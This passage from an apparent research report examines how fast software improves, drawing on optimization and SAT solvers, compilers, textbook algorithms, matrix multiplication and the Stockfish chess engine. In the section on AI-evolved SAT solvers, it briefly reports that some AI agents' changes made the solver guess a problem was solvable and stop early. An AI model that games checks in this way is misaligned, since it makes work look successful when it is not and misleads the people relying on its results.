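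Bloom and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that ideas in some fields become easier to find at first and harder later. A new tool or a better understanding of a disease can make a new set of discoveries possible, which researchers then gradually exhaust. The law of motion with a single fixed β cannot describe this pattern, because it makes research productivity move in only one direction as A rises. An economist using only data from 1975 to 1985 would have estimated a negative β for cancer research and predicted accelerating progress, just before research productivity began to fall. Records of progress in AI software often cover a decade or less.

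## Optimization and logic solvers

A programmer can run a program from 1988 on a modern computer, give it the same problem as its latest successor and compare the times, which separates better software from faster hardware. Medicine doesn't allow this kind of test, because nobody can treat the cancer patients of 1975 again with the methods of 2006. Some of the longest records of such software comparisons come from solvers, which are general-purpose programs for optimization and logic problems. Airlines use them to schedule crews, power companies to run grids and chip makers to check designs.

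### What solvers do

A linear program is the problem of choosing the best values for a set of quantities when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums. For example, a refinery might choose how much of each crude oil to buy so that it meets demand at the lowest cost. Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, describes a linear program from 1947 as the first that anyone solved. It had 77 variables and took 120 person-days to solve. Solvers now regularly handle millions of variables.

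A mixed-integer program adds the rule that some quantities must be whole numbers, because a firm cannot send half a truck. This makes the problem much harder. The standard method, branch and bound, first ignores the rule and solves the linear program. If the answer is 3.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into one version with at most 3 trucks and another with at least 4, and repeats the process on each. It drops any branch that cannot beat the best solution so far. The tree of branches can grow to millions of nodes, so most research is on keeping it small.

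SAT solvers, named after the satisfiability problem, take a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables and either find values that meet every condition or prove that none exist. An engineer can use a solver to check whether any input makes a circuit give the wrong answer. Every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case, so solvers rely on rules of thumb, called heuristics, that exploit the structure of real problems.

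Researchers in this field have kept good archives. Entrants to the yearly SAT Competition must publish their source code, according to its *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*. In the main track, a solver that reports a problem as unsolvable must also supply a proof that another program can check. But the archives don't record how much work went into each solver, and commercial vendors don't publish this information, so any estimate of r for solvers needs a proxy for research effort.

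### Twenty years of faster code

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues ran the leading commercial solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same desktop computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one, because the solvers' relative speeds vary from problem to problem, sometimes by a factor of 1,000. They took a geometric mean of the speed-ups so that a few extreme cases would not dominate.

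To measure hardware's contribution, they ran the old code on both a Pentium III computer and the new machine.

| Source of speed-up | Factor over about 20 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming algorithms | 9 | 11% |
| Mixed-integer algorithms | 50 | 20% |
| Hardware | 20 | 15% |
| Mixed-integer, algorithms and hardware together | 1,000 | 35% |

The yearly rates use continuous compounding, as does the 35% for chip density. Koch and colleagues' 22% for mixed-integer algorithms is the same growth compounded once a year.

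The comparison does not fully separate software gains from hardware gains. The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores, while most of the old ones could use only one. The algorithmic gains therefore include those from adapting programs to parallel hardware.

### Problems the old solvers could not finish

These averages include only the problems that the old solvers could finish within a day, which were 56 of 60 linear programs but only 105 of 339 mixed-integer ones. In the 2017 edition of the standard test collection, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149.

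Counting each failure as taking exactly one day would make the new solvers 830 times faster on these problems, but that figure depends on the choice of time limit. Across the whole 2017 collection, the average speed-up is 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. Koch and colleagues therefore rightly report the 50-fold speed-up and the newly solvable problems separately, so no single number describes the progress.

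Estimates of how much faster CPLEX, a leading commercial solver, became between its 1991 and 2007 versions depend heavily on the method. Andrea Lodi, in one of the earlier studies that Koch and colleagues review, compared the two versions directly and found an average speed-up of 68 times. Bixby, who wrote the original CPLEX, multiplied together the speed-ups between successive versions and got 29,530. The 1991 version could solve only 15% of the test models within the time limit, so the direct comparison understates most of the largest gains. In Bixby's comparisons, the older version in each pair could finish many more of the models, which probably explains most of the difference.

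Lodi's figure amounts to growth of 26% a year and Bixby's to 64%. For the same research effort, Bixby's figure would make r about two and a half times as high.

Some of the measured gains may be too large. Koch and colleagues note that vendors have tuned their products on the standard test collections. Their study also left out problems that the new solvers could not finish within six hours, and some problems from 2003 remain unsolved despite much effort.

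Commercial rivalry adds to the difficulty. In his talk *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019, updated March 2026), Mittelmann says that the solver company Gurobi advertised a 2.7-fold lead over CPLEX in 2018 using 99 problems selected from 240. Gurobi apologized, and its two main competitors asked Mittelmann to remove their results from his benchmarks.

Mittelmann now shuffles the order of the rows and columns in the test problems, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. When he changed the shuffle after a conference in late 2025, the average time of OptVerse, a solver he describes as AI-based, rose from 117 to 173 seconds. That could mean OptVerse had been tuned to the earlier version of the test.

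### Where the mixed-integer gains came from

Progress in mixed-integer programming was uneven. In the studies that Koch and colleagues review, CPLEX sped up about 12-fold between 1997 and 2002, or 50% a year, and 4.7-fold over the following ten years, or 15% a year. The two studies used different test problems, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

Bixby attributes the burst to solver developers adopting older ideas. Mathematicians had been publishing ways to tighten these problems since the 1950s, mainly cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without removing any whole-number ones. Commercial solvers used few of these ideas until 1998, when CPLEX's developers worked through what Bixby calls the theoretical backlog.

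As with new crop varieties, some of the research came long before the gains it produced, in this case decades before. An estimate of the returns to research would therefore have been very high if it counted only CPLEX's developers, and close to zero if it covered only the 1970s.

Koch and colleagues also describe diminishing returns. Each new idea now helps a smaller share of problems than earlier ones did, because it typically exploits one special structure or repairs one weakness. Developers can keep adding such ideas, but need more of them for the same average gain. Koch and colleagues still report significant improvements in every release. According to Bixby's figures, six successive Gurobi upgrades between 2009 and 2017 each made the solver 1.3 to 2.5 times faster, and the last gain was the largest. Bixby co-founded Gurobi and the figures come from the company's own tests, but they show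 no sign of a slowdown.

Running the old solvers on a machine several times faster would have let them solve few additional problems, because only 14 took them between two hours and a day. Koch and colleagues add that new hardware is becoming less suited to better algorithms. New processors mostly offer more cores, which can search more branches at once, while better algorithms leave fewer branches to search. The old solvers finished two of the 339 problems without branching, and the new ones finished 25.

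### Linear programming looked finished twice

By Bixby's account, people in the mid-1980s thought that linear programming software had improved about as much as it could. At the time, an airline's model with 6,711 variables was considered unsolvable. The usual method was the simplex algorithm, which moves from corner to corner along the edges of the region of allowed solutions. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a method that cuts through the interior of the region instead. Such interior-point methods transformed the field in the 1990s, but developers unexpectedly improved simplex codes enough to keep up.

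Bixby illustrates the gains with a production-planning model that has 1.6 million variables. On a computer that was modern in 2002, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days to solve it, the 1997 version took an hour and a half, and the 2003 version took 59 seconds. Software alone therefore produced a 43,500-fold speed-up in 15 years, or about 71% a year, continuously compounded.

A single showcase model exaggerates the typical gain. An earlier study by Bixby found an average speed-up of only 2.3 times across 677 models between 1997 and 2001, though it was over 20 times for the largest models. He estimated that algorithms contributed about a thousandfold speed-up from 1987 to 2001, which is still around 50% a year.

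Then progress slowed sharply. In 2017 Bixby told an audience that there had been little progress since 2004 and that practitioners considered linear programming a solved problem. The 9-fold gain that Koch and colleagues measured over two decades is consistent with this, especially since part of it probably came before 2004. They found that theory had barely advanced and much of the improvement came from more careful programming and from parallel computing.

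The next change came with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train AI models. Interior-point methods solve a large system of equations at each step, which is difficult to spread over the thousands of small processing units in a GPU. First-order methods take many steps that each require little computation, mainly multiplying a matrix by a vector, which GPUs do very quickly. Koch and colleagues report that none of the leading solvers used GPUs as of 2020.

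Mittelmann's benchmarks help separate the effect of the new method from that of the new hardware. He tested solvers on 65 linear programs, requiring solutions that met all the conditions to within a small error. PDLP is a first-order solver for ordinary processors, and cuPDLP uses the same basic method on a GPU.

| Solver | Method and hardware | Average time | Solved, of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPT | Established methods, ordinary processor | 25 seconds | 65 |
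| PDLP | First-order, ordinary processor | 421 seconds | 50 |
| cuPDLP | First-order, H100 GPU | 47 seconds | 56 |
| COPT, GPU version | First-order, H100 GPU | 21 seconds | 64 |

On an ordinary processor, the first-order method was about 17 times slower than the best established code. Running it on a GPU made it about 9 times faster, and further work on the software then made it as fast as the established code. Neither the method nor the hardware would have been enough alone. A researcher who tested first-order methods only on ordinary processors would have had good reason to abandon them.

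The average also doesn't show that the new approach is most useful on some very large problems. Mittelmann lists 12 much larger problems, with up to 250 million variables, that he ran on a newer GPU, the B200. At least one GPU solver finished 11 of them, mostly within 20 minutes. Conventional solvers could already handle a problem of similar size, since Koch and colleagues mention a linear program with 200 million variables that one of them could solve in an hour and a half. The GPU results are therefore a large improvement in speed on some very large problems, rather than a large increase in the size of problem that can be solved.

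First-order methods also lose much of their advantage when users need precise answers. On a related class of problems with quadratic objectives, Mittelmann found that one GPU solver took about 8 times as long when he tightened the permitted error from one part in ten thousand to one part in a hundred million. It also solved 13 of the 21 problems instead of 19.

As with cancer research, a single fixed β does not fit this history. The pace of improvement fell from about 50% a year to around 11%, then picked up again in part of the field when different hardware made a different kind of algorithm worthwhile. The difficulty of finding the next improvement therefore depends partly on the hardware available.

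### Old SAT solvers on new computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared two decades of progress in SAT solvers with two decades of progress in hardware. They ran three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer, and three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer. They also ran each group of solvers on the computer from its own era. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

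| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Any of the three old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Any of the three new solvers | 124 | 198 |

Together, the new solvers solved 124 problems on the old machine, and the old solvers solved the same number on the new machine. The new solvers averaged 94 problems each, against 80 for the old ones. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

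The two kinds of progress also strengthened each other. Starting from 87 problems, new software and new hardware each added 37 alone, but together they added 111. MapleSat is the clearest example. It was the best of the six solvers on the new computer but the weakest of the new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware. Running new software on old machines will therefore understate what the software contributes in normal use.

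The choice of problems limits how far the result generalizes. Fichte and colleagues needed problems small enough for a 1999 computer, and they gave each solver only 512 megabytes of memory. They took the problems from a set that developers had widely used to tune solvers, which favors the newer programs. We also cannot convert a count of solved problems into a speed-up, so the experiment gives no growth rate to compare with the 11% and 20% for the other solvers.

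### The dispute over a breakthrough

Some researchers doubt that SAT solvers have improved much. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) quotes the view that there had been "no major performance breakthrough" in nearly two decades, and attributes it to Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, who created Grasp and are among the founders of modern SAT solving.

To answer them, Biere and colleagues collected the past winners of the SAT competitions and reran them on identical computers. They had to write almost 10,000 lines of corrections to get the old programs working. An extended version, *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (2024), added the 2023 winner and a collection of 5,355 problems from past competitions. Each solver had 5,000 seconds per problem.

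| Solver | 2022 problems solved, of 400 | 2023 problems solved, of 400 | Past problems solved, of 5,355 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997) | 7 | 15 | 795 |
| Chaff (2001) | 47 | 87 | 1,715 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 190 | 141 | 3,027 |
| Glucose (2012) | 201 | 156 | 3,199 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 237 | 181 | 3,570 |
| Kissat (2020) | 276 | 220 | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | 281 | 232 | 3,930 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |

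Solvers clearly improved, including on problems created after the solvers were written. Biere and colleagues see "quantum leaps every 3-5 years", but acknowledge a conflict of interest because they organize the solver competition or submit solvers to it.

Whether any of these leaps was a breakthrough depends on what it is compared with. Clause learning, from the late 1990s, was the last change that everyone calls a breakthrough. Earlier solvers guessed values and backtracked whenever they reached a contradiction. A clause-learning solver also works out which guesses caused the contradiction and adds a condition that rules out that combination.

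Fichte and colleagues also measured this step by testing solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to represent different periods. On the 2019 computer, Knuth's backtracking solver solved 4 of the 200 problems and his clause-learning solver solved 98. The best modern solver, which reflects twenty years of smaller improvements to the same basic method, solved 195. The skeptics are right that no single idea since clause learning has had a comparable effect, but the smaller improvements together increased the number of problems solved by about as much.

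The figures for the 5,355 past problems also suggest that progress has slowed. The number solved by the winner rose by about 190 a year from 2001 to 2008, by about 70 a year from 2008 to 2020, and hardly at all in the next three years. Part of the slowdown is due to a limit of the test, because the remaining problems are the hardest. On the 100 problems from the 2002 competition, every winner from 2019 to 2022 solved exactly 80.

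Results depend heavily on the choice of problems. The 2023 winner solved 53 more problems than the 2022 winner on the 2023 set, but 9 fewer on the 2022 set and 24 fewer on the large collection. Entrants must submit new test problems along with their solvers, and Biere and colleagues think that teams in 2023 submitted problems that suited their own techniques. Year-to-year comparisons are therefore a poor guide to the pace of progress. The comparison over two decades is more reliable because the differences are far larger than this effect.

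### Solvers written by AI

By 2025, a small group of specialists had spent years refining the leading SAT solvers, with modest gains. If the good ideas had run out, adding more researchers would have achieved little. Work by AI agents has since tested this prediction.

AE-Kissat-MAB, a modified version of Kissat, won the main track of the 2025 SAT Competition. It solved 327 of 400 problems, against 321 for the runner-up, an official version of Kissat (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*). Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025, *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers*) had language models propose strategies and write the code, and kept the best variants over many rounds. The changes were mostly to one function, which decides how the solver chooses between search strategies each time it restarts. The gain was confined to problems that have a solution. CaDiCaL,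 from the same group as the official Kissat, won on problems without one.

In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA gave AI agents much more freedom. They started with five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 cycles, one AI model planned changes and another edited the code, which was tens of thousands of lines long. Other programs then checked the new solver's answers and proofs. If the solver passed, the team ran it on all 400 problems from 2024 and returned the results to the agents.

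Yu and colleagues then tested the evolved solvers on the 2025 problems, which the agents had never seen. The best solved 347. In the same tests, AE-Kissat-MAB solved 334 and the official Kissat solved 331, both slightly more than in the competition because the hardware was different. Yu and colleagues call the 2025 winners human-designed, but language models had rewritten part of AE-Kissat-MAB, so the official Kissat's 331 is the fairer human baseline.

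A gain of 16 problems is similar to what the human-written winners achieved over several years. The agents made it mostly by combining and adjusting known techniques. They merged strengths of the five starting solvers, let the solver switch between heuristics based on recent results, and stored its data more compactly. A SAT solver has hundreds of settings and heuristics that affect each other, and specialists had only had time to try a small fraction of the combinations. The agents' work resembles the use of the theoretical backlog in 1998 because it drew on ideas that were already available.

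Yu and colleagues say their own knowledge of SAT solvers is limited, yet they improved on the specialists' code. This fits the suggestion that AI may reduce the burden of knowledge. But human guidance was still important. Before the team wrote detailed rules for the agents, 20 cycles produced 7 failures and 8 much worse solvers. Some changes made the solver guess that a problem was solvable and stop early.

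The agents also needed a lot of testing. One full run of the 400 problems could take up to about 560 hours of processor time, which Yu and colleagues spread over 800 machines to finish in roughly an hour. SAT suits this approach unusually well because a program can check every answer and the tests take fairly little computation. Returns diminished even within the experiment, as the agents made rapid progress in the first 5 to 10 cycles but needed about 50 to beat the 2025 winner on the 2024 problems.

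Other teams have also found improvements, though some had to do preparatory work first. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes a team that rebuilt a solver out of separate modules, because the parts of established solvers depend on each other too closely for a language model to change them safely. The rebuilt solver was initially slower than the leading solvers, but it was faster on several sets of problems after the model found new heuristics for it.

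Sun, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSAT*, likewise had models rewrite only the heuristics. They considered it impractical for a model to write a complete solver from scratch. That judgment seems out of date. Their project began in 2024, and *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, March 2026) reported that a coding agent had built an entire solver for a related kind of logic problem, with no human-written code. The solver was competitive on standard tests, but the agent used a published algorithm, so this is evidence of programming ability more than of new ideas.

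New techniques still matter alongside this kind of refinement. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a research group's account of the 2026 competition, reports that the winner of the main track combined Kissat with Satsuma, a new tool for symmetry breaking. Many problems contain interchangeable parts, such as identical machines in a schedule, and a solver can waste most of its time searching versions of the problem that differ only in their labels. Satsuma adds conditions that leave fewer of these versions to search. Extra computing power helped much less. In the same competition, a parallel solver called Mallob solved 300 problems with 32 processor cores and 1,000 seconds for each problem. With 800 cores and 200 seconds, five times as much computing, it solved 301.

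## Compilers and textbook algorithms

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor, and an optimizing compiler also reworks those instructions so that they run faster. Because it must leave a program's results unchanged, it has much less freedom than a solver, which can skip most of its search once someone finds a better method. The compiler may move a calculation out of a loop if the answer is the same every time, keep a frequently used number in the processor's fastest memory, or copy a short function into the place that calls it. Researchers have worked on such techniques since the 1950s, but programs have gained speed from them only slowly.

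### Proebsting's law

In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed, partly as a joke, that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years, or about 4% growth a year. He was alluding to Moore's law, whose doubling time people often give as 18 months.

*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) explains how the law was derived. A program is compiled twice, once with optimizations on and once with them off, and the ratio of the two running times measures everything that optimization contributes. Proebsting assumed a ratio of 4 and a research history of 36 years, which gives one doubling every 18 years. Scott says those two numbers were picked to give 18.

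Scott then ran the test on a workstation, using standard test programs. Optimization sped up eight programs that mostly handle whole numbers by an average factor of 3.3, and nine scientific programs by a factor of 8.1. Over the 45 years since 1955, that is about 2.7% and 4.8% a year (Scott gives slightly higher rates). Hardware was improving by about 60% a year at the time.

Even with optimizations off, the compiler used some techniques that early compilers lacked, so the ratio understates total progress. But for the scientific programs, Scott compared the manufacturer's optimized results with unoptimized code from a different compiler, so part of the 8.1 may come from the difference between compilers. An average over 45 years also can't show whether the gains were shrinking.

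Comparing an old compiler with a new one, both with optimizations on, gives a better idea of the recent pace. In a 2022 blog post, also called *On Proebsting's Law*, a programmer compiled the same library for processing 3D shapes with 2010 and 2020 versions of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, and timed the results on the same computer. Across 12 algorithms, the newer compiler's code was about 13% faster on average. The largest improvement was a 26% cut in running time, while three algorithms improved by 2% or less or became slower. The newer compiler took more than twice as long to compile the library.

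| Comparison | Speed-up | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proebsting's assumption | 4 | 36 | 3.9% |
| Scott, whole-number programs | 3.3 | 45 | 2.7% |
| Scott, scientific programs | 8.1 | 45 | 4.8% |
| LLVM, 2010 to 2020 | 1.13 | 10 | 1.2% |

At 1.2% a year, speed doubles about every 60 years. The blog post suggests changing the law's doubling time to 50 years "and the interval keeps growing", but warns against taking the results too seriously because they came from an evening's work. Its author had already tuned the library's code by hand, which left less for a compiler to improve.

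LLVM has not always improved from version to version either. *Performance Regression in LLVM*, a study posted on the project's forum, compared successive versions of its C compiler, clang, with version 8. At a basic optimization setting, version 12 made a program that runs Perl scripts 3.5% faster, but version 20 made it only 0.9% faster. Another test program ran 22% faster with version 20. The Shape of Code's *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time* (2012) looked at releases of GCC, the other main free compiler, and concluded that the usual method of testing it on standard programs is no longer useful. Differences of a few percent between versions are therefore weak evidence.

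None of these sources records how much research went into compilers, so the growth rates alone do not give r. If research effort had grown by 5% a year, r would be about 0.8 at Proebsting's rate and 0.24 at the LLVM test's rate.

### Constant factors and necessary work

Most compiler optimizations make each step of a program faster but do not change how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Sorting a million names by comparing every name with every other takes on the order of a trillion comparisons. A good compiler might make each comparison four times faster. A better sorting method would need only about 20 million comparisons, but a compiler will not normally switch to one because it does not detect that the code is sorting.

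The gains are also limited by the work that the program has to do. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds, and spends 4 of them on work that no rewriting can avoid. The first round of research halves the avoidable part from 6 seconds to 3, which makes the program 1.43 times faster. The next three halvings speed it up by factors of 1.27, 1.16 and 1.09. The speed-ups shrink even if each halving is as easy as the last, and the program can never become more than 2.5 times faster than it was at the start.

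The law of motion has no such limit. With a constant β, however large, enough research effort can always double A again. Near a ceiling, β in effect rises without bound, so an estimate of β from the early years will be too optimistic for later years.

A constant-factor speedup can still be enormous if the starting point is bad. The online essay *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* reports that a simple Python program took over two minutes to multiply two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, while the standard numerical library took 40 milliseconds, making it more than 3,000 times faster. Such libraries do roughly as many multiplications as the simple program but waste far less time on other work. Compilers show small gains partly because their developers made the largest savings long ago.

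Measuring speed also misses part of what compiler research achieves. Proebsting himself concluded that researchers might do better to work on programmers' productivity. In a reply reported by Scott, the computer scientist Bill Pugh argued that optimization can serve that goal too. Programmers save time by using high-level languages, which let them combine general-purpose pieces instead of spelling out each operation. Such code can be slow if the compiler translates it literally, but if an optimizer removes the overhead, programmers can write in the convenient style and still get a fast program. A test that compiles the same old program with two compilers doesn't measure this benefit, because nobody has rewritten the program to take advantage of it.

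### How often algorithms improve

A better algorithm can save far more computation than a compiler because its advantage grows with the size of the input. Computer scientists classify algorithms by how the number of steps grows with n, the input size, and usually ignore constant factors. When the input doubles, an algorithm whose steps grow as n² needs four times as many steps, while one whose steps grow as n needs twice as many.

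In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) surveyed progress in algorithms using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped algorithms into 113 families, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if the number of steps it needed for the hardest inputs grew more slowly with input size. On average, a family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

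Just under half of the families improved little or not at all. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because researchers switched from a method whose running time grew exponentially with the problem size, n, to one whose running time grew as a fixed power of n. Sherry and Thompson compared these rates of improvement with the growth in processor speed from 1978 to 2017.

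| Size of problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement per year in the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family overtakes hardware only at a problem size of about a trillion. The rows of the table all reflect the same discoveries and differ only in problem size. For finding the nearest of n points, the best algorithm cuts the work by a factor of 15 when n is 100 and by a factor of nearly 4 million when n is 100 million. So old discoveries become more valuable without any new research as faster computers let people take on larger problems. Anyone who estimates r from such gains may credit research with an improvement that partly came from hardware.

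The first algorithm in a family was often a brute-force method that nobody would have run on a large problem, so measuring from it makes the gains look larger than any user experienced.

Other choices make progress look too small. Sherry and Thompson left out approximate methods and methods that only spread the work over more processors. They also counted a change from one exponential method to another as no progress, because large problems remained out of reach. By these rules, the gains of modern SAT solvers would not count, since their worst case is still exponential. Users may therefore have seen gains even where Sherry and Thompson found "little or no improvement".

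Ignoring constant factors seems to have caused less error. Sherry and Thompson could reconstruct the actual number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of families, and the improvements were nearly the same size as when constant factors were ignored. They warn that the remaining families may be different, because complicated algorithms are harder to reconstruct and may also have larger constants.

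Progress was fastest in the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families then known and founded 23 new ones. Both rates fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the easy ideas had been fished out, or that researchers turned to approximate methods. Progress may also have slowed because some algorithms are already as good as mathematics allows.

A clear example is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Researchers cut this to n², then to n log n, and by 1982 to n. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillionfold improvement on paper in five years. Since then, only constant-factor improvements have been possible, because any correct method has to read every number at least once.

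### Matrix multiplication

Usually nobody knows the fewest steps needed to solve a problem. For more than fifty years this was true of matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in neural networks. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the result, for a total of n³. The matrix multiplication exponent is the lowest power of n that any method can approach.

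The mathematician Volker Strassen made the first improvement on the exponent of 3 in 1969. He had set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes eight multiplications, according to Quanta Magazine (2021), but found a way to do it with seven. His method also works when each entry is a block of numbers, so a programmer can apply it to a large matrix, then to the blocks within it, and so on. Each doubling of n then multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, which gives an exponent of 2.81.

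| Date | Best known exponent | Increase in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 8 times |
| 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 5.19 times |
| 2026, before OpenAI's results | 2.3712 | 5.17 times |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 times |

After the late 1980s, progress nearly stopped. The computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the gains since 1987 had been small and extremely difficult to obtain. Then, in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released a series of results from an internal AI model. The first lowered the exponent to 2.258 and the next, on 2 October, to 9/4, or 2.25. In at most about a week and a half, the record fell nearly thirty times as much as it had in the previous 36 years.

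Mathematicians soon reworked the result. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, gave an account of it in October. So did Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, whose version shows where the number comes from. It starts with a way to obtain c + 2 products of polynomials from only c multiplications, at the price of making some of the polynomials slightly longer. Repeating the step in many variables compounds the saving. For any whole number c from 2 upward, the method can approach this exponent:

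exponent = 3/2 · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

When c is 10, this is 2.367, already below the old record. When c is 100, it is 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the argument. If an algorithm had a lower exponent, someone could use it to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually become smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such algorithm exists. OpenAI also wrote the result for the exponent in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

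Many researchers had expected the answer to be an exponent of 2, the lowest possible, since any method has to produce n² numbers. By early 2026, the long stall near 2.37 suggested that little improvement remained, but the exponent could still fall by 0.12. That was about a third of the drop those researchers thought possible. A slowdown shows that the next improvement is hard for current researchers using current methods, but it is poor evidence of how much improvement remains.

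Proofs of this kind are rare. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the theorem about lists of distinct words was the first on a problem of its type to give a lower bound that grows faster than the size of the input, for circuits built from simple logical operations. For most problems, then, researchers cannot say how far the best known algorithm is from the best possible one.

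### Why a better exponent may not make code faster

Exponents leave out constant factors, and for matrix multiplication these are enormous. Suppose the ordinary method takes n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices and a new one takes K times n^2.25. The new method is faster only when n^0.75 is larger than K. If K were a million, n would have to exceed 100 million, and storing one such matrix at two bytes per number would take 20 petabytes. The matrices in a neural network typically have thousands or tens of thousands of rows.

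Pass calls the 9/4 algorithm "galactic", a term for methods that are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Getting closer to 9/4 takes more variables and more rounds of the construction, which makes the constant even larger. The record-holding methods from 1990 onward had the same problem, and Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of any of them. Strassen's method has a much smaller constant, but it needs extra additions and moves more data, and processors are built to run the ordinary method very fast.

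The exponent is thus a poor measure of A in the law of motion. It fell by a quarter between 1969 and 2026, but almost none of the later decline made programs faster. Meanwhile, programmers made code run thousands of times faster than naive versions without changing the exponent.

### Which parts of AI software have a ceiling

In AI software, the closest counterparts to compilers are improvements to kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. Engineers measure a kernel's efficiency as a percentage of the chip's maximum arithmetic speed, so it cannot exceed 100%. A kernel at 25% can become at most four times faster, and one at 80% at most 1.25 times. Gains from reducing the time chips spend waiting for data from each other are limited in the same way. Both kinds of improvement may produce a burst of progress, but they cannot continue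 indefinitely.

Even this ceiling is fixed only while the task stays the same. If engineers store each number in 8 bits instead of 16, many chips can do about twice as many operations per second. This changes the results slightly, so a compiler could not do it on its own, but AI researchers can if the model still works well enough.

This freedom is the main difference between a compiler and the rest of AI software. Researchers who design a model or a training method do not have to reproduce any particular calculation, so they may reach the performance they want with a smaller network, better data or a different way of learning. In the standard design for language models, for instance, the model compares each piece of a text with every earlier piece, so doubling the length of the text quadruples that part of the work. Designs that compare fewer pieces change how the work grows with the length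 of the text, as a better textbook algorithm does, and the texts are long enough for this to matter.

For the same reason, the new lower bound on matrix multiplication puts no useful limit on the efficiency of AI. The bound applies to exact products, and researchers can use approximate ones or find a design that needs fewer products. Training a model to a given standard must take some minimum amount of computation, but nobody has proved a useful estimate of it.

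## The chess engine Stockfish

Stockfish is a free chess program that plays far better than any human. Its records show both how much it has improved and how much work that took, while the records for compilers and textbook algorithms show only the improvement. Volunteers develop Stockfish in public, test nearly every change on a shared system and log the results. Erdil and colleagues used these logs to estimate β and λ separately, which was not possible with the data on the US economy. Epoch AI gives the result more weight than its other estimates for software because the data are the best available.

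### A log of every test

A developer with an idea submits it to Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays the changed engine against the current one. Stockfish's guide for contributors, *Creating my first test*, asks developers to submit each idea separately. The changed engine normally has to pass a test of fast games, with 10 seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move, and then a test of games six times as long. Fishtest keeps playing until the evidence is clear enough to accept or reject the change. One simplification, tested only to check that it didn't weaken the engine, took 38,008 fast games and 91,232 slower ones.

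Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests Fishtest completed per day. For A, they used the project's regular measurements of playing strength in Elo points, with 255 data points from 2013 onward. A player rated 100 Elo points higher than an opponent scores about 64% against them.

An Elo gain is not yet an efficiency gain. But a chess engine also gets stronger when it has more time to think, so they could ask how much extra computing time would have produced the same improvement. On the advice of a leading Stockfish developer, they used this conversion:

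efficiency gain = e^(Elo gain / 143)

A gain of 99 points therefore counts as a doubling of A, meaning that the new version plays as well as the old one in half the time.

### The fitted values

Real progress is irregular, so Erdil and colleagues added chance to the law of motion. In their version, a given amount of testing produces a random amount of progress, and β and λ determine the typical amount. They looked for the parameter values that make the recorded history most likely. To get standard errors, they repeated the fit 100 times on resampled data.

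| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| λ | 0.39 | 0.08 |
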